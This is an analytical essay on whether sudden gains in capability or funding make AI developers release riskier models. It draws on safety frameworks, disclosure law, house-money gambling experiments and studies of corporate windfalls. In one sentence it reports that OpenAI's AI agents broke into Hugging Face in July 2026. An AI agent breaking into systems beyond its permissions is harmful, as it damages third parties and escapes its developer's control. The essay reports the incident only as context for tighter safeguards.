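# Whether capability windfalls change AI developers' appetite for risky releases

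## What the question means and what would count as evidence

The question is whether a sudden gain makes an AI developer's next releases riskier, safer or neither. A developer makes such a gain when it trains a model well ahead of anything its rivals have, closes a very large funding round, or sells shares on the stock market for the first time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide when to release each large AI model they train, to whom, and with what protections. These decisions can endanger people outside the company, because a capable model can help someone break into computers or make a weapon, and it can act in ways its developer did not intend.

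### Kinds of windfall

A capability windfall is a sudden gain in a developer's model capability, or in the money or computing power used to increase it, that is large relative to what the developer had before. Ten billion dollars, for example, would transform a start-up but hardly change what Google could do in a year.

Some windfalls improve a developer's position relative to its rivals. A developer's lead is how far its best model is ahead of the nearest rival's, usually stated in months, so it depends on the rival's progress as well as its own. A developer can improve its model greatly and gain no lead because everyone else improved as much, or gain a lead without improving its model because a competitor's training run failed. Outsiders see only the models that companies release or announce, but a developer decides what to release based on its own belief about where it stands, which may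 rest on unreleased models and rumours about its rivals' models.

Funding, by contrast, does not change the ranking of models on the day a round closes, because the money takes months or years to become chips, data centres and better models. It is also less sudden than it looks. A stock-market flotation takes long preparation, so a developer may start to behave like a richer company, or like one that will soon answer to public shareholders, before any cash arrives.

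Computing power is partly like money and partly like competitive position. A developer can use the same chips to train the next model, serve paying customers, or run safety tests and monitoring, so how it divides them is evidence about its appetite for risk.

### Appetite and risk taken

Release risk is the probability and severity of harm from making a model available, given the testing, safeguards and access limits in place. The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks signatories that develop the most capable models to estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale harm. The estimate can be as rough as the word "moderate" or as exact as a percentage range for probability and a euro range for severity.

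Risk appetite is the amount of release risk a developer is willing to accept for a given benefit. It can differ considerably from the risk the developer ends up taking. In bank supervision, the Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) distinguishes the risk an institution is willing to assume (appetite) from the most it could assume with its present resources (capacity) and its exposure at a point in time (profile). A windfall of money immediately raises capacity, since the developer can now survive a lawsuit or a withdrawn product that would have ruined it before. Whether it also raises appetite is an open question. The analogy with banks is imperfect, because much of the harm from a bad model would fall on outsiders, and the developer's new money doesn't help them bear it.

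A developer can take more risk without its appetite for risk changing. Suppose it spends two weeks testing and repairing every model, which always halves the chance of a serious accident. For its old model, this reduced the chance from 2% to 1%. Its new model is twice as hazardous, so the same two weeks reduce the chance from 4% to 2%. The developer is now taking twice the risk, but if its private limit was 3% all along, neither its appetite nor its procedure has changed.

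If the developer extends the test to four weeks, and the second two weeks remove half the risk left after the first two, the chance of an accident returns to 1%. Someone counting days of testing would record a large increase in caution, although the developer has only kept the risk where it was.

Appetite is defined "for a given benefit," so changes in benefit matter too. If a developer accepts a 2% risk instead of 1%, but the new model is also worth twice as much to its users, the developer is trading risk for benefit at its old rate. A higher accepted risk is therefore weak evidence of a larger appetite unless we also know what the developer expected to gain.

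Developers mostly don't publish limits on the risk they will accept, so outsiders have to infer their appetite for risk from their conduct. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the best current practice is to let capability thresholds (statements of what a model can do) stand in for a decision about how much risk is acceptable. Developers often leave out a safety margin, and often do not say how they would add several risks together. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 4% on setting a risk tolerance because the developer promised in its policy to bring risks to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level without saying what that level was.

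### Three rival predictions

One prediction is that people become less cautious after a gain. People who have just won sometimes gamble more freely, as if the winnings were not fully their own. Economists call this the house money effect. The leaders of an AI company might treat a new fortune or a comfortable lead the same way.

The opposite prediction is that a windfall makes developers more cautious. Testing delays revenue, and monitoring a model takes computing power that could have served customers. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of one developer's new monitoring at about 20%. A developer with spare cash or time can accept these losses more easily than one without.

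Others hold that only the fear of falling behind matters. Race models, mathematical models in which competitors trade safety for speed to reach a prize first, usually assume this. On this view, a developer's wealth has no effect of its own; the gap to its rivals matters, and the developer to watch is one that knows it is behind. One company's windfall could therefore make another company's releases more dangerous, which a study of only the company that had the windfall would miss.

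The table sets out what each view predicts for a developer's appetite for risky releases.

| View | It gets new money, same rank | It gains a lead | A rival pulls ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gain loosens caution | Rises | Rises | No change |
| A gain pays for caution | Falls | Falls | No change |
| Only fear of falling behind matters | No change | Falls | Rises |

The view that gains let developers be more cautious and the view that only fear of rivals matters both predict careful behaviour by a leader, so observing it does not help us choose between them. New funding that leaves the developers' ranking unchanged is a better test, but only for a while, because rivals know that this year's funding will help build next year's model and may react to the announcement. The effects could also operate together and cancel out, so seeing no change after a windfall would not prove that it had no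 effect.

### The documents developers publish

Much of the evidence on releases comes from documents developers write about themselves. The most important is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which safeguards a model must have before further training or release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "if-then commitments" as a key part of these policies. Under such a commitment, the developer must respond in a stated way if a model reaches a stated level of capability.

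OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a typical example, sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. An internal group of company leaders recommends which safeguards to require, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Because "sufficiently" leaves room for judgement, a change in OpenAI's appetite for risk could affect its release decisions without any change in the text.

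Frameworks vary enough to make companies awkward to compare. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models, notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores while most other developers do not. A December 2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six organisations, including Mistral AI, that had agreed to a set of voluntary safety commitments but had not yet published a framework.

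Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets the required caution depend on what rivals do or on who is ahead. Under such a clause, a change in the lead can lower the required safeguards without anyone breaking a rule. By comparison, the Financial Stability Board advises banks against setting risk limits strictly by reference to their peers.

A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards at release. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) criticises most published cards for covering the model but not the system around it, including controls on who can log in, how fast users can send requests and what the developer records. These controls affect release risk as much as the model's training does, so a card may show only part of the protection.

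Restricted release means making a model available only to selected users, or with its most dangerous functions withheld. Samwald and colleagues list several ways to do this: admitting vetted users first, widening access as monitoring results come in, or holding back the model's parameters, which are the learned numbers that anyone with enough hardware could use to run it. A developer can tighten access to a model on its own servers at any time, but it cannot recall parameters that other people have already downloaded.

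### What outsiders can observe

Five things leave traces that someone outside the company can check. Each needs some care.

- Testing time, meaning the days between testers' first access to a near-final model and its release. Better automated tests let a team do more in a week, so a shorter period need not mean a weaker test. Who did the testing matters as well, and the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight developers on their use of outside evaluators.
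- Breadth of access: whether the first users are a few vetted organisations, all paying customers, or anyone who cares to download the parameters. A developer's own use of a model before release is much harder to see, though it can be dangerous too.
- The safeguards the developer required, read together with the capability level it assigned to the model. A developer can lighten its duties by weakening a safeguard, or by deciding that the model falls just below the threshold.
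- A missing or late system card. Lateness is easy to date and hard to explain away, but a punctual card may still say little.
- Departures from the developer's own policy, including changes to the policy shortly before a release. A model can comply fully with a framework that its developer rewrote the month before, so the fair comparison is with the earlier version as well as the current one.

Law has made some of these traces easier to find. California's law on large AI developers, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), requires a report on each new frontier model by the time it is deployed, and a system card can serve as that report. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under the EU code, signatories give their fullest account to a regulator, the EU's AI Office, in a Model Report that includes a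 detailed justification for accepting the risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* describes their duty to the public as publishing summaries "as necessary".

Publishing a model card promptly is weaker evidence of a developer's attitude to risk when the law requires publication than when it is voluntary. Comparisons between periods before and after such a law took effect have to account for this.

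### Rival explanations

If a developer's next release after a windfall looks riskier or safer, several things other than a changed appetite for risk could explain the difference.

The most basic difficulty is that stronger models are more hazardous. A leap in capability brings extra hazard in the same model, so a developer can take more risk even if it makes release decisions exactly as before. The extra hazard may also trigger stricter safeguards under rules written years earlier, which would look like new caution. Funding windfalls are easier to interpret in this respect, because money does not change a model the developer has already trained.

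Funding poses a separate problem because developers raise money in order to release models. A company with a strong model nearly ready appeals to investors and needs to pay for the computers that will run it, so it raises a round before the release. This order makes it look as if the money led to the release, even though the company raised it for a release it had already planned.

Incidents, laws and political pressure can also change a developer's behavior without changing how much risk it would choose to run if left alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates the company's stronger safeguards to the aftermath of a July 2026 incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and says that the new requirements slow its releases. OpenAI had already published a second framework in May 2026 to show how its practices line up with Californian and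 European law. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* ties the company's deal with outside evaluators to political pressure. Growth can also bring legal duties, since the heavier obligations in the California law apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Developers also choose much of what they disclose. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards, which are similar to system cards but shorter, and found that technical categories appeared in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. California forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but lets developers redact trade secrets and security details, so a card's statements are more reliable evidence than its omissions. Outside assessors depend on the developer too. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi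 Mowshowitz quotes the terms that one assessor, Apollo Research, accepted. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. A windfall could itself distort the record, because a company that hires more safety staff may find and publish more faults, and so appear more reckless than a poorer rival that didn't look for them.

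Limits on access caused by a shortage of computing power can be mistaken for caution. A developer that lacks the chips to serve everyone has a commercial reason to limit access, and safety is a more flattering explanation than shortage. When new chips arrive and access widens, the developer can seem to have become less cautious. The type of restriction gives some evidence of the motive. Usage caps and waiting lists suggest a shortage, while withheld functions and checks on who the users are suggest concern about hazards, though a developer can have both motives at once.

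Comparing the developer with a rival that had no windfall in the same months would help with several of these problems. Both companies faced the same laws and read about the same incidents, so a difference between them would be stronger evidence than a change in either one. But this comparison assumes that the windfall didn't affect the rival. If the fear of falling behind matters, the windfall also changes the rival's behaviour, because the rival is now behind or more worried about being behind. A widening gap between the two could then mean that the developer became more careful or that the rival became less careful, and only each company's record before the windfall can help show which happened.

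## Experiments on risk-taking after gains, 1979 to 2023

The expectation that a gain makes people less cautious comes mostly from experiments on gambling. Those experiments grew out of a theory of choice that, in its simplest reading, predicts that a gain makes people more cautious.

### Why prospect theory predicts a cautious winner

In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed that people judge a gamble by its possible gains and losses rather than by how rich it would leave them. People measure these gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. A value function describes how much satisfaction or pain each gain or loss brings.

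Prospect theory's value function is concave for gains, so winning $200 feels less than twice as good as winning $100. It is usually convex for losses, so a second $100 lost hurts less than the first. It is also steeper for losses than for gains, which is known as loss aversion. *Why are gainers more risk seeking* (Peng, Miao and Xiao, 2013) cites earlier estimates that a loss usually weighs 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) kept the function's shape when they revised the theory.

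A woman who has just won $100 and is not yet used to it still measures gains and losses from her wealth before the win. The curve flattens as gains grow, so another $50 would add less satisfaction than losing $50 would take away, and she should refuse an even bet. If she has got used to the win, her reference point has moved up to her new wealth. Losing $50 would then hurt twice as much as winning $50 would please her, so she should refuse more firmly.

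A person who has lost money and has not accepted the loss is on the convex part of the curve, where gambling looks attractive. As this predicts, small investors often sell winning shares too early and hold on to losing ones.

### The house money effect

In *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, Thaler and Johnson (1990) studied choices in which people first gained or lost and then decided whether to gamble further. Some of the experiments used real money. People who were ahead took more risk, which is called the house money effect. According to a later summary in *The effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking*, most people took less risk after a loss, unless the gamble gave them a chance to win back what they had lost. This exception is called the break-even effect.

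Thaler and Johnson explained the winners' choices by building on prospect theory, in which Kahneman and Tversky had supposed that people edit a gamble, simplifying and rearranging it, before they evaluate it. Under Thaler and Johnson's editing rule, someone who is ahead treats a further win as a separate gain but subtracts a further loss from the earlier winnings, so the loss only counts as a reduction in the gain until the winnings run out. People keep wins separate because two wins feel better than one. For example, a man who wins $50 in one lottery and $25 in another may be happier than a man who wins $75 in a single draw.

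A worked example shows how much depends on the editing. Suppose that gains of $50, $100 and $150 are worth 55, 100 and 140 units of satisfaction, and that a loss of $50 costs 110 units. The figures are invented but have the shape Kahneman and Tversky described. The woman who is $100 ahead can stop or bet $50 on a coin toss.

| How she reckons | Value of stopping | Value of the toss | Her choice |
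|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up everything since she began | 100 | half of 140 plus half of 55 = 97.5 | Stops |
| Forgets the earlier win | 0 | half of 55 minus half of 110 = −27.5 | Stops |
| Follows Thaler and Johnson's rule | 100 | half of (100 + 55) plus half of 55 = 105 | Tosses |

The editing rule makes the toss attractive because she measures a possible win from her current position, where gains feel largest, and a possible loss from her position before the earlier gain, so it does not feel like a loss.

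This advantage disappears as the stake grows. If the stake were the whole $100, winning would be worth 100 + 100 and losing nothing, so the toss would average 100, the same as stopping. Beyond that point she would be risking her own money and loss aversion would return. Peng and colleagues mention a 1990 experiment that fits this pattern. The experimenters gave 35 people $30 each, and 21 of them accepted an even bet of $10, but only 15 accepted one of $20.

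### What winners feel when they lose the winnings

Peng and colleagues asked whether people think the way the editing rule describes. Their 915 participants were Chinese university students, nearly all the stakes were imaginary, and most of the experiments used only men.

In one experiment, 380 students at a military medical university each answered a single question. Of those who imagined having just won ¥100, 52% would take an even bet of another ¥100, compared with 34% of those who imagined carrying ¥100 of their allowance. This difference is a moderate house money effect. But when another group saw the bet in the form the editing rule implies (¥100 for certain, or an even chance of getting ¥100 now and a further ¥100 later), only 27% chose to gamble.

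Peng and colleagues concluded that the editing rule does not produce the effect, but this seems premature. The stake was the entire earlier win, the case where the rule predicts indifference, and a 52% acceptance rate looks much like indifference. The rewritten question also called the money an allowance rather than winnings, and under the researchers' own theory that change alone should make people more careful.

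Their evidence about feelings is harder to reconcile with Thaler and Johnson's rule. When forty postgraduates imagined winning ¥100 and then losing it again, 35 expected to be unhappy. Thirty-two thought of the result as losing the ¥100 they had won, whereas the rule predicts that they would think of it as a gain shrinking to zero. Losing winnings is therefore still a loss, but apparently a less painful one than losing other money. On a scale of unhappiness from 1 to 5, students rated losing ¥100 of gambling profit at 2.33 and losing ¥100 of allowance at 3.25.

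The most informative experiment held students' total wealth and luck constant. Every student imagined having a ¥100 allowance, winning another ¥100, and then setting aside ¥100 for a birthday present for their mother. When the present came out of the allowance, leaving the winnings, 46% would bet again, compared with 32% when it came out of the winnings, leaving the allowance. A good mood or a sense of being on a lucky streak cannot explain the difference, because both groups had the same win. Their willingness to bet depended on whether the remaining money was winnings or allowance. Economists call this sorting of money by its source or purpose mental accounting.

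The researchers acknowledge a problem with all of these questions. A student who dislikes even bets would have refused the opening one and never been ahead. Such a student may therefore have answered for an imaginary gambler, and only experiments with real stakes can resolve that uncertainty.

### Money that arrives and money won by taking a risk

Experimenters have often used "house money" to mean both the cash they give participants at the start and the profits participants make by gambling with it. *Windfall Gains and House Money* (2023) separated the two in an experiment with 241 economics students at Kiel University in Germany.

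Each student had €8 and could buy up to ten lottery tickets in each of two rounds. A ticket cost €0.40 and had an even chance of paying €1, for an average profit of ten cents. A student indifferent to risk would therefore have bought all ten. A coin toss decided whether all of a student's tickets won or all lost. One group received the €8 just before playing, a second received it a week earlier, and a third earned it by filling in questionnaires for about half an hour.

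The source of the money made a large difference in the opening round. Of the 60 students who had just been given the money, all bought something and 17 bought the maximum. Of the 58 who had worked for it, five bought the maximum and nine bought nothing. Students who had held the money for a week fell in between, so people seem to start treating a gift as their own money after even a short delay.

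By contrast, neither winners nor losers of the opening round in these three groups changed their purchases significantly in the second round. Some people bought more, some bought fewer, and about a third bought the same number. A fourth group, which had made a provisional choice a week earlier, became more cautious after both wins and losses, perhaps because the provisional choice had kept its opening purchases artificially high.

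The absence of a house money effect here is not conclusive. To measure a change properly, the researchers excluded students who had bought no tickets or all ten, which left about 130 people across the three groups, roughly half of them winners. A sample that small could miss a small effect. But if winnings had an influence close to that of the free €8, it should have been visible.

Gamblers outside the laboratory look more like Thaler and Johnson's participants. Suhonen and Saastamoinen (2018), in *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?*, followed individual bettors on horse races. After gains, these bettors made riskier wagers, mostly with the money they had won. After losses, they bet more cautiously, and although they liked to break even, they did not necessarily take longer odds to do so. Unlike in the classroom experiments, the bets were real and made with people's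 own money. But people who bet on horses have chosen to gamble. Racing bets also differ from the even bets at Kiel in a way that matters, because they can pay many times the stake.

### Whether the gain has been cashed in

In *The realization effect* (2016), the economist Alex Imas offered a way to reconcile some of the conflicting results. He distinguished paper losses, which exist only as a running total, from realized losses. He defined realization as "an event in which money or another medium of value is transferred between accounts". His participants took more risk after a paper loss and less after a realized one. In *Closing a mental account* (2020), Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber repeated his experiment with more people and asked whether the same was true of gains.

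Their explanation is that a person opens a mental account at the start of a run of bets and closes it when money changes hands. While the account is open, earlier gains make later losses hurt less, and a win that makes up an earlier loss is especially welcome. Once it closes, the person judges new bets without counting those earlier gains and losses.

The experiment's lottery used a die. One number in six paid seven times the stake, a profit of six times, and the other five lost it. Suppose an ordinary loss counts twice as much as an equal gain. For each euro staked, a player with no history then expects one-sixth of 6 minus five-sixths of 2, or about −0.67, and should refuse the bet. A player with a comfortable paper gain counts losses only once and expects 1 − 0.83, or about +0.17. For a player far enough behind, gains that repair the loss also count double, which gives 2 − 1.67, or about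 +0.33. Cashing in the gain or loss returns both players to −0.67. The model predicts only the direction of changes in risk-taking, because with these weights nobody would bet at the outset, yet participants staked about 90 cents each.

In the main experiment, 203 participants each received €8 in an envelope and could stake up to €2 on each of four throws. After the third throw, half of them settled up. Losers handed back money from the envelope, and winners received their winnings in cash. The others saw their totals on a screen and continued without settling up.

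| Position after three throws | Group | Average stake, third throw | Average stake, fourth throw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had won at least once | Gains on paper | €0.71 | €0.84 |
| Had won at least once | Settled in cash | €0.73 | €0.64 |
| Had lost every time | Losses on paper | €0.78 | €0.82 |
| Had lost every time | Settled in cash | €0.80 | €0.68 |

For winners, the gap between the two changes was 22 cents, about 30% of the average stake at that stage. This was statistically significant but rests on only 71 people. For losers, the gap was 16 cents, less than half of the 38 cents Imas had found, and could have arisen by chance. When Merkle and colleagues pooled their data with his, the effect was clear for gains and losses together. Winners who had not cashed in almost never staked more than they had won, as one would expect if they were treating their winnings as the house's money and protecting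 their own.

Merkle and colleagues then ran different lotteries with 304 more participants, some with even chances and others with a likely small gain and an unlikely large loss. The difference between paper and realized gains disappeared, mainly because people with paper gains no longer raised their stakes. The Kiel study, which used even chances and paper gains, also found no change. The two studies suggest that winnings encourage further gambling mainly when the next gamble offers a small chance of a large gain and a limited possible loss.

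Evidence on people who take risks for a living is mixed. Merkle and colleagues cite one study in which futures traders took less risk in the afternoon after a profitable morning, and another, in a similar setting, that found the opposite.

### From a gambler to a company

The subjects in these experiments differ from an AI developer in several ways, and the differences do not all push in the same direction.

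The stakes in these experiments are tiny. A student may lose €2, whereas an executive who approves a bad release may lose a career. Large stakes might make people reckon more carefully or might strengthen the same feelings, and experiments with €8 cannot show which. The limit that winners observe probably does carry over. If executives regard a windfall as house money, it should make them bolder only about accidents whose cost to the company it would cover. Executives at a company that has just raised $10 billion might worry less about a $500 million lawsuit without becoming more willing to risk the company's survival.

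A company also decides as a group, as OpenAI does when it chooses a model's safeguards. A finance director who thinks of the new money as a debt to investors may restrain a founder who thinks of it as winnings. If everyone is celebrating the same success, they may encourage one another to take risks. None of these experiments tested groups, so the studies of firms in the next section are better evidence of how groups respond to gains.

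These experiments differ from AI releases most importantly in who bears the loss. Every participant gambled with money that would otherwise have been their own, and the house money effect makes losing it hurt less. Suppose an accident would cost a developer $1 billion in fines and lost customers and cost outsiders $9 billion. A windfall might make the developer less afraid of losing the $1 billion. A developer that ignores outsiders would disregard nine-tenths of the harm even without a windfall, so the house money effect is a secondary problem for it. If a developer does take outsiders seriously, the experiments don't imply that a windfall would reduce its concern for them, because no participant could hurt anyone else.

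The effect of paper gains also depends on the kind of gamble. A routine release of a slightly better model will probably make a moderate profit but has a small chance of causing a very expensive accident, so it resembles the lotteries in which paper gains had no effect. The release of an entirely new sort of product will probably earn little but might create a market, so it resembles the long shots in which paper gains did have an effect. Merkle and colleagues remark that corporate managers usually face less lottery-like choices than their die-throwing participants did.

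It is also unclear which windfalls would feel like house money. The closest match to the free €8 is a lead that a developer gains because a rival's training run fails, since the developer did nothing to earn it. A lead from the developer's own successful training run comes from a risk it took, like the winnings at Kiel that had no detectable effect. Investors' money usually follows months of persuasion and comes with expectations, so executives may regard it much as the students regarded money they had worked for. If so, funding rounds should make executives less cautious to a smaller degree than a lucky lead does. This ranking extrapolates from small experiments, and I would not put much weight on it.

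Mental accounting could even make a developer safer. Peng and colleagues asked students whether they would spend ¥800, almost a month's income, on a luxury tie. Only 2% said they would if the money came from their allowance, compared with 24% if they had won it gambling. People spend windfalls more readily, and a company can spend one on extra tests and outside evaluators, or on holding a model back for another month. If a developer has wanted to do more safety work but thought it could not afford to, the psychology of windfalls predicts that it will do more after a windfall.

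### Whether a higher valuation is a realized gain

When a developer raises money at a higher valuation, its existing shareholders, including founders and employees, make a paper gain, because their shares are worth more but they have received no money. The company receives cash, but it sold new shares to get it, so the cash is not a realized gain in Imas's sense.

Going public does not necessarily change this. The company may sell new shares for cash while its executives keep all of theirs, often because they have agreed not to sell for some months. Their gains are still only figures on a screen, like the running totals of the participants who did not settle up. An executive realizes the gain only by selling shares, either on the stock market or earlier, in a private sale that the company arranges for its staff.

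There is good reason to doubt that the laboratory pattern would hold for the people who approve releases. If it did, they would be boldest after the valuation rose and before they sold their shares, and more careful after they sold. But a participant with €3 of paper winnings could stake €1 and be sure of keeping the other €2. An executive whose wealth is in company shares cannot protect part of it this way, because a disastrous release would lower the value of every share, including those owned before the windfall. Paper gains are therefore a much less reliable buffer against losses for the executive, who might well become protective of them. Testing which effect occurs would require comparing release decisions with the dates on which the decision-makers sold shares, as well as with the date of the funding round.

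## How firms behave after windfalls and successes, 1986 to 2022

Managers have less freedom with a windfall than gamblers do, because directors and lenders can stop them from spending it and shareholders can ask for it back. Economists therefore first studied corporate windfalls as a conflict over who controls the cash, and only later studied how they affect risk.

### Why managers keep spare cash

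*Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) defines free cash flow as the cash left over once a firm has funded every project expected to earn more than the cost of capital. Shareholders would do better to take this money and invest it elsewhere, but managers have reasons to keep it. A bigger firm gives them more power, usually higher pay, and more senior posts to offer their staff. Paying for projects with the firm's own cash also saves them from convincing outside investors.

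Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and consumption then fell, which left oil companies with high profits and too much capacity. They kept exploring for oil at a loss and bought businesses they did not know how to run, including a retailer (Mobil) and an office-equipment maker (Exxon). Jensen proposed debt as a remedy, because managers can cut dividends but risk bankruptcy if they miss an interest payment.

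Jensen thought debt mattered less for fast-growing firms that have many profitable projects but no free cash flow, since they must keep returning to investors, who evaluate them each time. An AI developer that spends more than it earns is in this position, but a very large funding round delays the next evaluation. A company that has raised enough for three years' spending has little need to persuade investors until the third year, and even then they mostly want to know whether its products will make money. The theory also predicts waste, which isn't necessarily dangerous, since managers with too much cash could squander it on either a reckless product or an oversized safety department.

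### Eleven companies that won lawsuits

Firms usually receive extra cash when business is good, which also gives them better projects to spend it on. Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, separated the two effects by studying firms that had won or settled lawsuits about past business, such as a broken contract or a patent on a discontinued product, so that the award brought money but no new opportunities. They found 110 companies in newspaper indexes for 1980 to 1986, and 11 remained after they excluded small awards, awards that affected current business, lawsuits the firm had lost and firms with missing records. The median award, after fees and taxes, equalled 22% of the firm's assets.

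Most of these firms had poor prospects. The median firm's market value was 52% of the book value of its assets, so managers who served their shareholders would have returned most of the money. Instead, the median firm spent about as much as the whole award on buying other businesses. It did not raise its dividend, and it increased its long-term debt by 15% of the award. Its three top executives received extra cash pay worth 16% of the award. DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a credit-collection business, and disposed of two of its three new businesses within two years.

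This behaviour contradicts the textbook model of perfect capital markets, in which a firm with nothing worthwhile to invest in returns its cash. It is also hard to explain by supposing that managers had good projects that investors, lacking information, had refused to fund. Blanchard and colleagues concluded that managers wanted to keep the firm alive and independent, with themselves in charge. Three firms made no significant acquisitions after the award, and all three merged with other companies within three years.

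Firms also used windfalls to pay for overdue obligations. UNC Resources closed its uranium and mining operations, and the environmental cleanup cost about 54% of its award. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that firms had put off such closures because they lacked the money.

Eleven firms are too few to support strong conclusions, as Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge, and most had little worth investing in. An AI developer with more planned projects than chips is more like Jamesbury, the one firm in the sample that seems to have had a good project waiting. Jamesbury began building a plant for its new products, and its investment rose by more than twice its award. Such a developer would probably use a windfall to do more of what it already wanted to do.

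Later work on ordinary cash flow suggests that extra cash takes time to affect investment. A research summary from the Hong Kong university HKUST (2012) describes a study by Dasgupta, Noe and Wang, who found that firms first use extra cash to reduce debt and build reserves, and invest more only later. Chang, Opie and colleagues examined three decades of cash-flow statements in *The Evolution of Corporate Uses of Cash Flow* and found that investment still responds to cash as strongly as it did. Because of the delay, someone who looked only at the first model a developer released after a funding round could miss the effect.

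### Richer drug firms try more unusual drugs

Blanchard and colleagues measured how much firms spent, but not how risky the spending was. Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2021), in *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, measured both, using a standard chemical score for how similar two molecules are. The score is the number of chemical fragments the two molecules share, divided by the number found in either. The heart drug Zocor scores 0.82 against the earlier Mevacor, so it counts as a close copy. Novel molecules are riskier investments, since a candidate one standard deviation more novel was 24% less likely to win approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but its patents were worth about 10% more.

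The windfall came from Medicare Part D, a 2003 law that extended public insurance for elderly Americans to drugs taken at home. Firms that sold drugs to the elderly could expect more income, but they also had a new reason to develop such drugs. Krieger and colleagues used patents to separate the two effects.

Suppose two firms each sell one drug that earns 75% of its revenue from elderly patients and another that earns 50%. Firm A's patent on the second drug is about to expire, as is Firm B's patent on the first. Both face the same new market, but A will earn more from it because competitors can soon copy the drug that B sells mostly to the elderly. The researchers' measure of exposure to the law is 75/(75 + 50) = 0.6 for A and 50/(75 + 50) = 0.4 for B.

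Across 270 firms, one standard deviation more exposure led to about 11% more new drug candidates. The increase came from the more novel molecules, with no clear rise in close copies. Firms also started developing more drugs for children, whom the new insurance did not cover, so the prospect of selling to the elderly cannot fully explain the increase.

Most of these firms already had enough money to develop another drug. Krieger and colleagues think the firms had avoided long shots because a run of failures might leave them short of cash later, when raising money would be expensive. Higher expected income made such a shortage less likely, and firms began to respond in 2004, two years before the insurance took effect. Among listed companies, those with little cash responded strongly and those with large reserves showed no significant response, but the difference between the groups was not always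 statistically significant. If AI developers behave similarly, a funding round should change the behavior of an independent start-up more than that of a laboratory owned by a rich company.

Dranove, Garthwaite and Hermosilla studied the same law in *Expected Profits and the Scientific Novelty of Innovation* and found little evidence that the extra demand led firms to try scientific approaches that nobody had used before. However, they were studying the effect of a larger market, while Krieger and colleagues were studying the effect of firms having more money. Healthcare Economist (2025), a blog, also contrasts Krieger's result with work on demand, and credits the cash with making new projects easier to finance. The different measures of novelty probably do not explain the disagreement, because Krieger and colleagues found much the same pattern when they classified drugs by their biological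 targets.

### Firms with more cash injure fewer workers

A drug firm that backs an unusual molecule mainly risks its own money, since it cannot sell the drug unless the FDA approves it. Workplace accidents are better evidence of how money affects the risks a firm imposes on other people. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched US government injury records for 25,380 workplaces from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of the 2,251 firms that owned them.

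They used three events that changed how much cash some firms had for reasons unrelated to safety. For each event, they compared workplaces whose owners gained or lost money with similar workplaces whose owners did not. The last column gives their estimate of how far injuries would fall, relative to the average rate, if a firm's cash flow rose by one standard deviation.

| Event | Firms affected | Implied fall in injuries |
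|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Firms with profits held abroad | 8.7% |
| Credit crisis, 2007–2008 | Firms with large debts falling due, which lost cash | 11.9% |
| Swings in the oil price, 2002–2009 | Oil producers, judged by their non-oil workplaces | 8.4% |

These figures are scaled up. The tax holiday raised the average affected firm's cash by only about 28% of a standard deviation, and its injury rate fell by roughly 2.4% of the average rate.

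Each comparison has weaknesses. The oil comparison includes only 150 affected workplaces at 19 firms. In the credit crisis comparison, the affected workplaces already differed from the others before the crisis, including in how their injury rates were changing. Outside these events, the simple link between cash flow and injuries disappears when Cohn and Wardlaw compare each workplace only with itself over time. Still, the results agree across three largely unrelated events, which is reasonable evidence that money affects workplace injuries.

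A firm that needs cash can easily cut safety spending, because training and new equipment cost money now but may not prevent an accident until years later. Cohn and Wardlaw cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. Investigators blamed it partly on a decision not to replace a worn valve, which they traced to pressure to cut costs.

### Commercial risk and risk to other people

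Extra money made drug firms more adventurous and workplaces safer. These results are compatible because unusual drugs and safety measures both require spending now for benefits that come later, if at all. A firm worried about running short of money neglects both. An AI developer with new money might likewise attempt a more ambitious model and test it for longer, so an ambitious product is poor evidence that the developer has become careless about other people.

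The comparison is less reassuring for AI than it looks because employers bear part of the cost of injuries. Workers expect higher pay for dangerous jobs, and accidents interrupt production. Cohn and Wardlaw found that firms' market value was about 6% lower for each standard deviation increase in the injury rate, though they doubt that injuries caused all of the difference. More cash let firms buy safety that was already partly in their own interest. If a criminal uses an AI model to empty someone's bank account, the victim can't charge the developer for that risk through higher wages, as a worker can with an employer.

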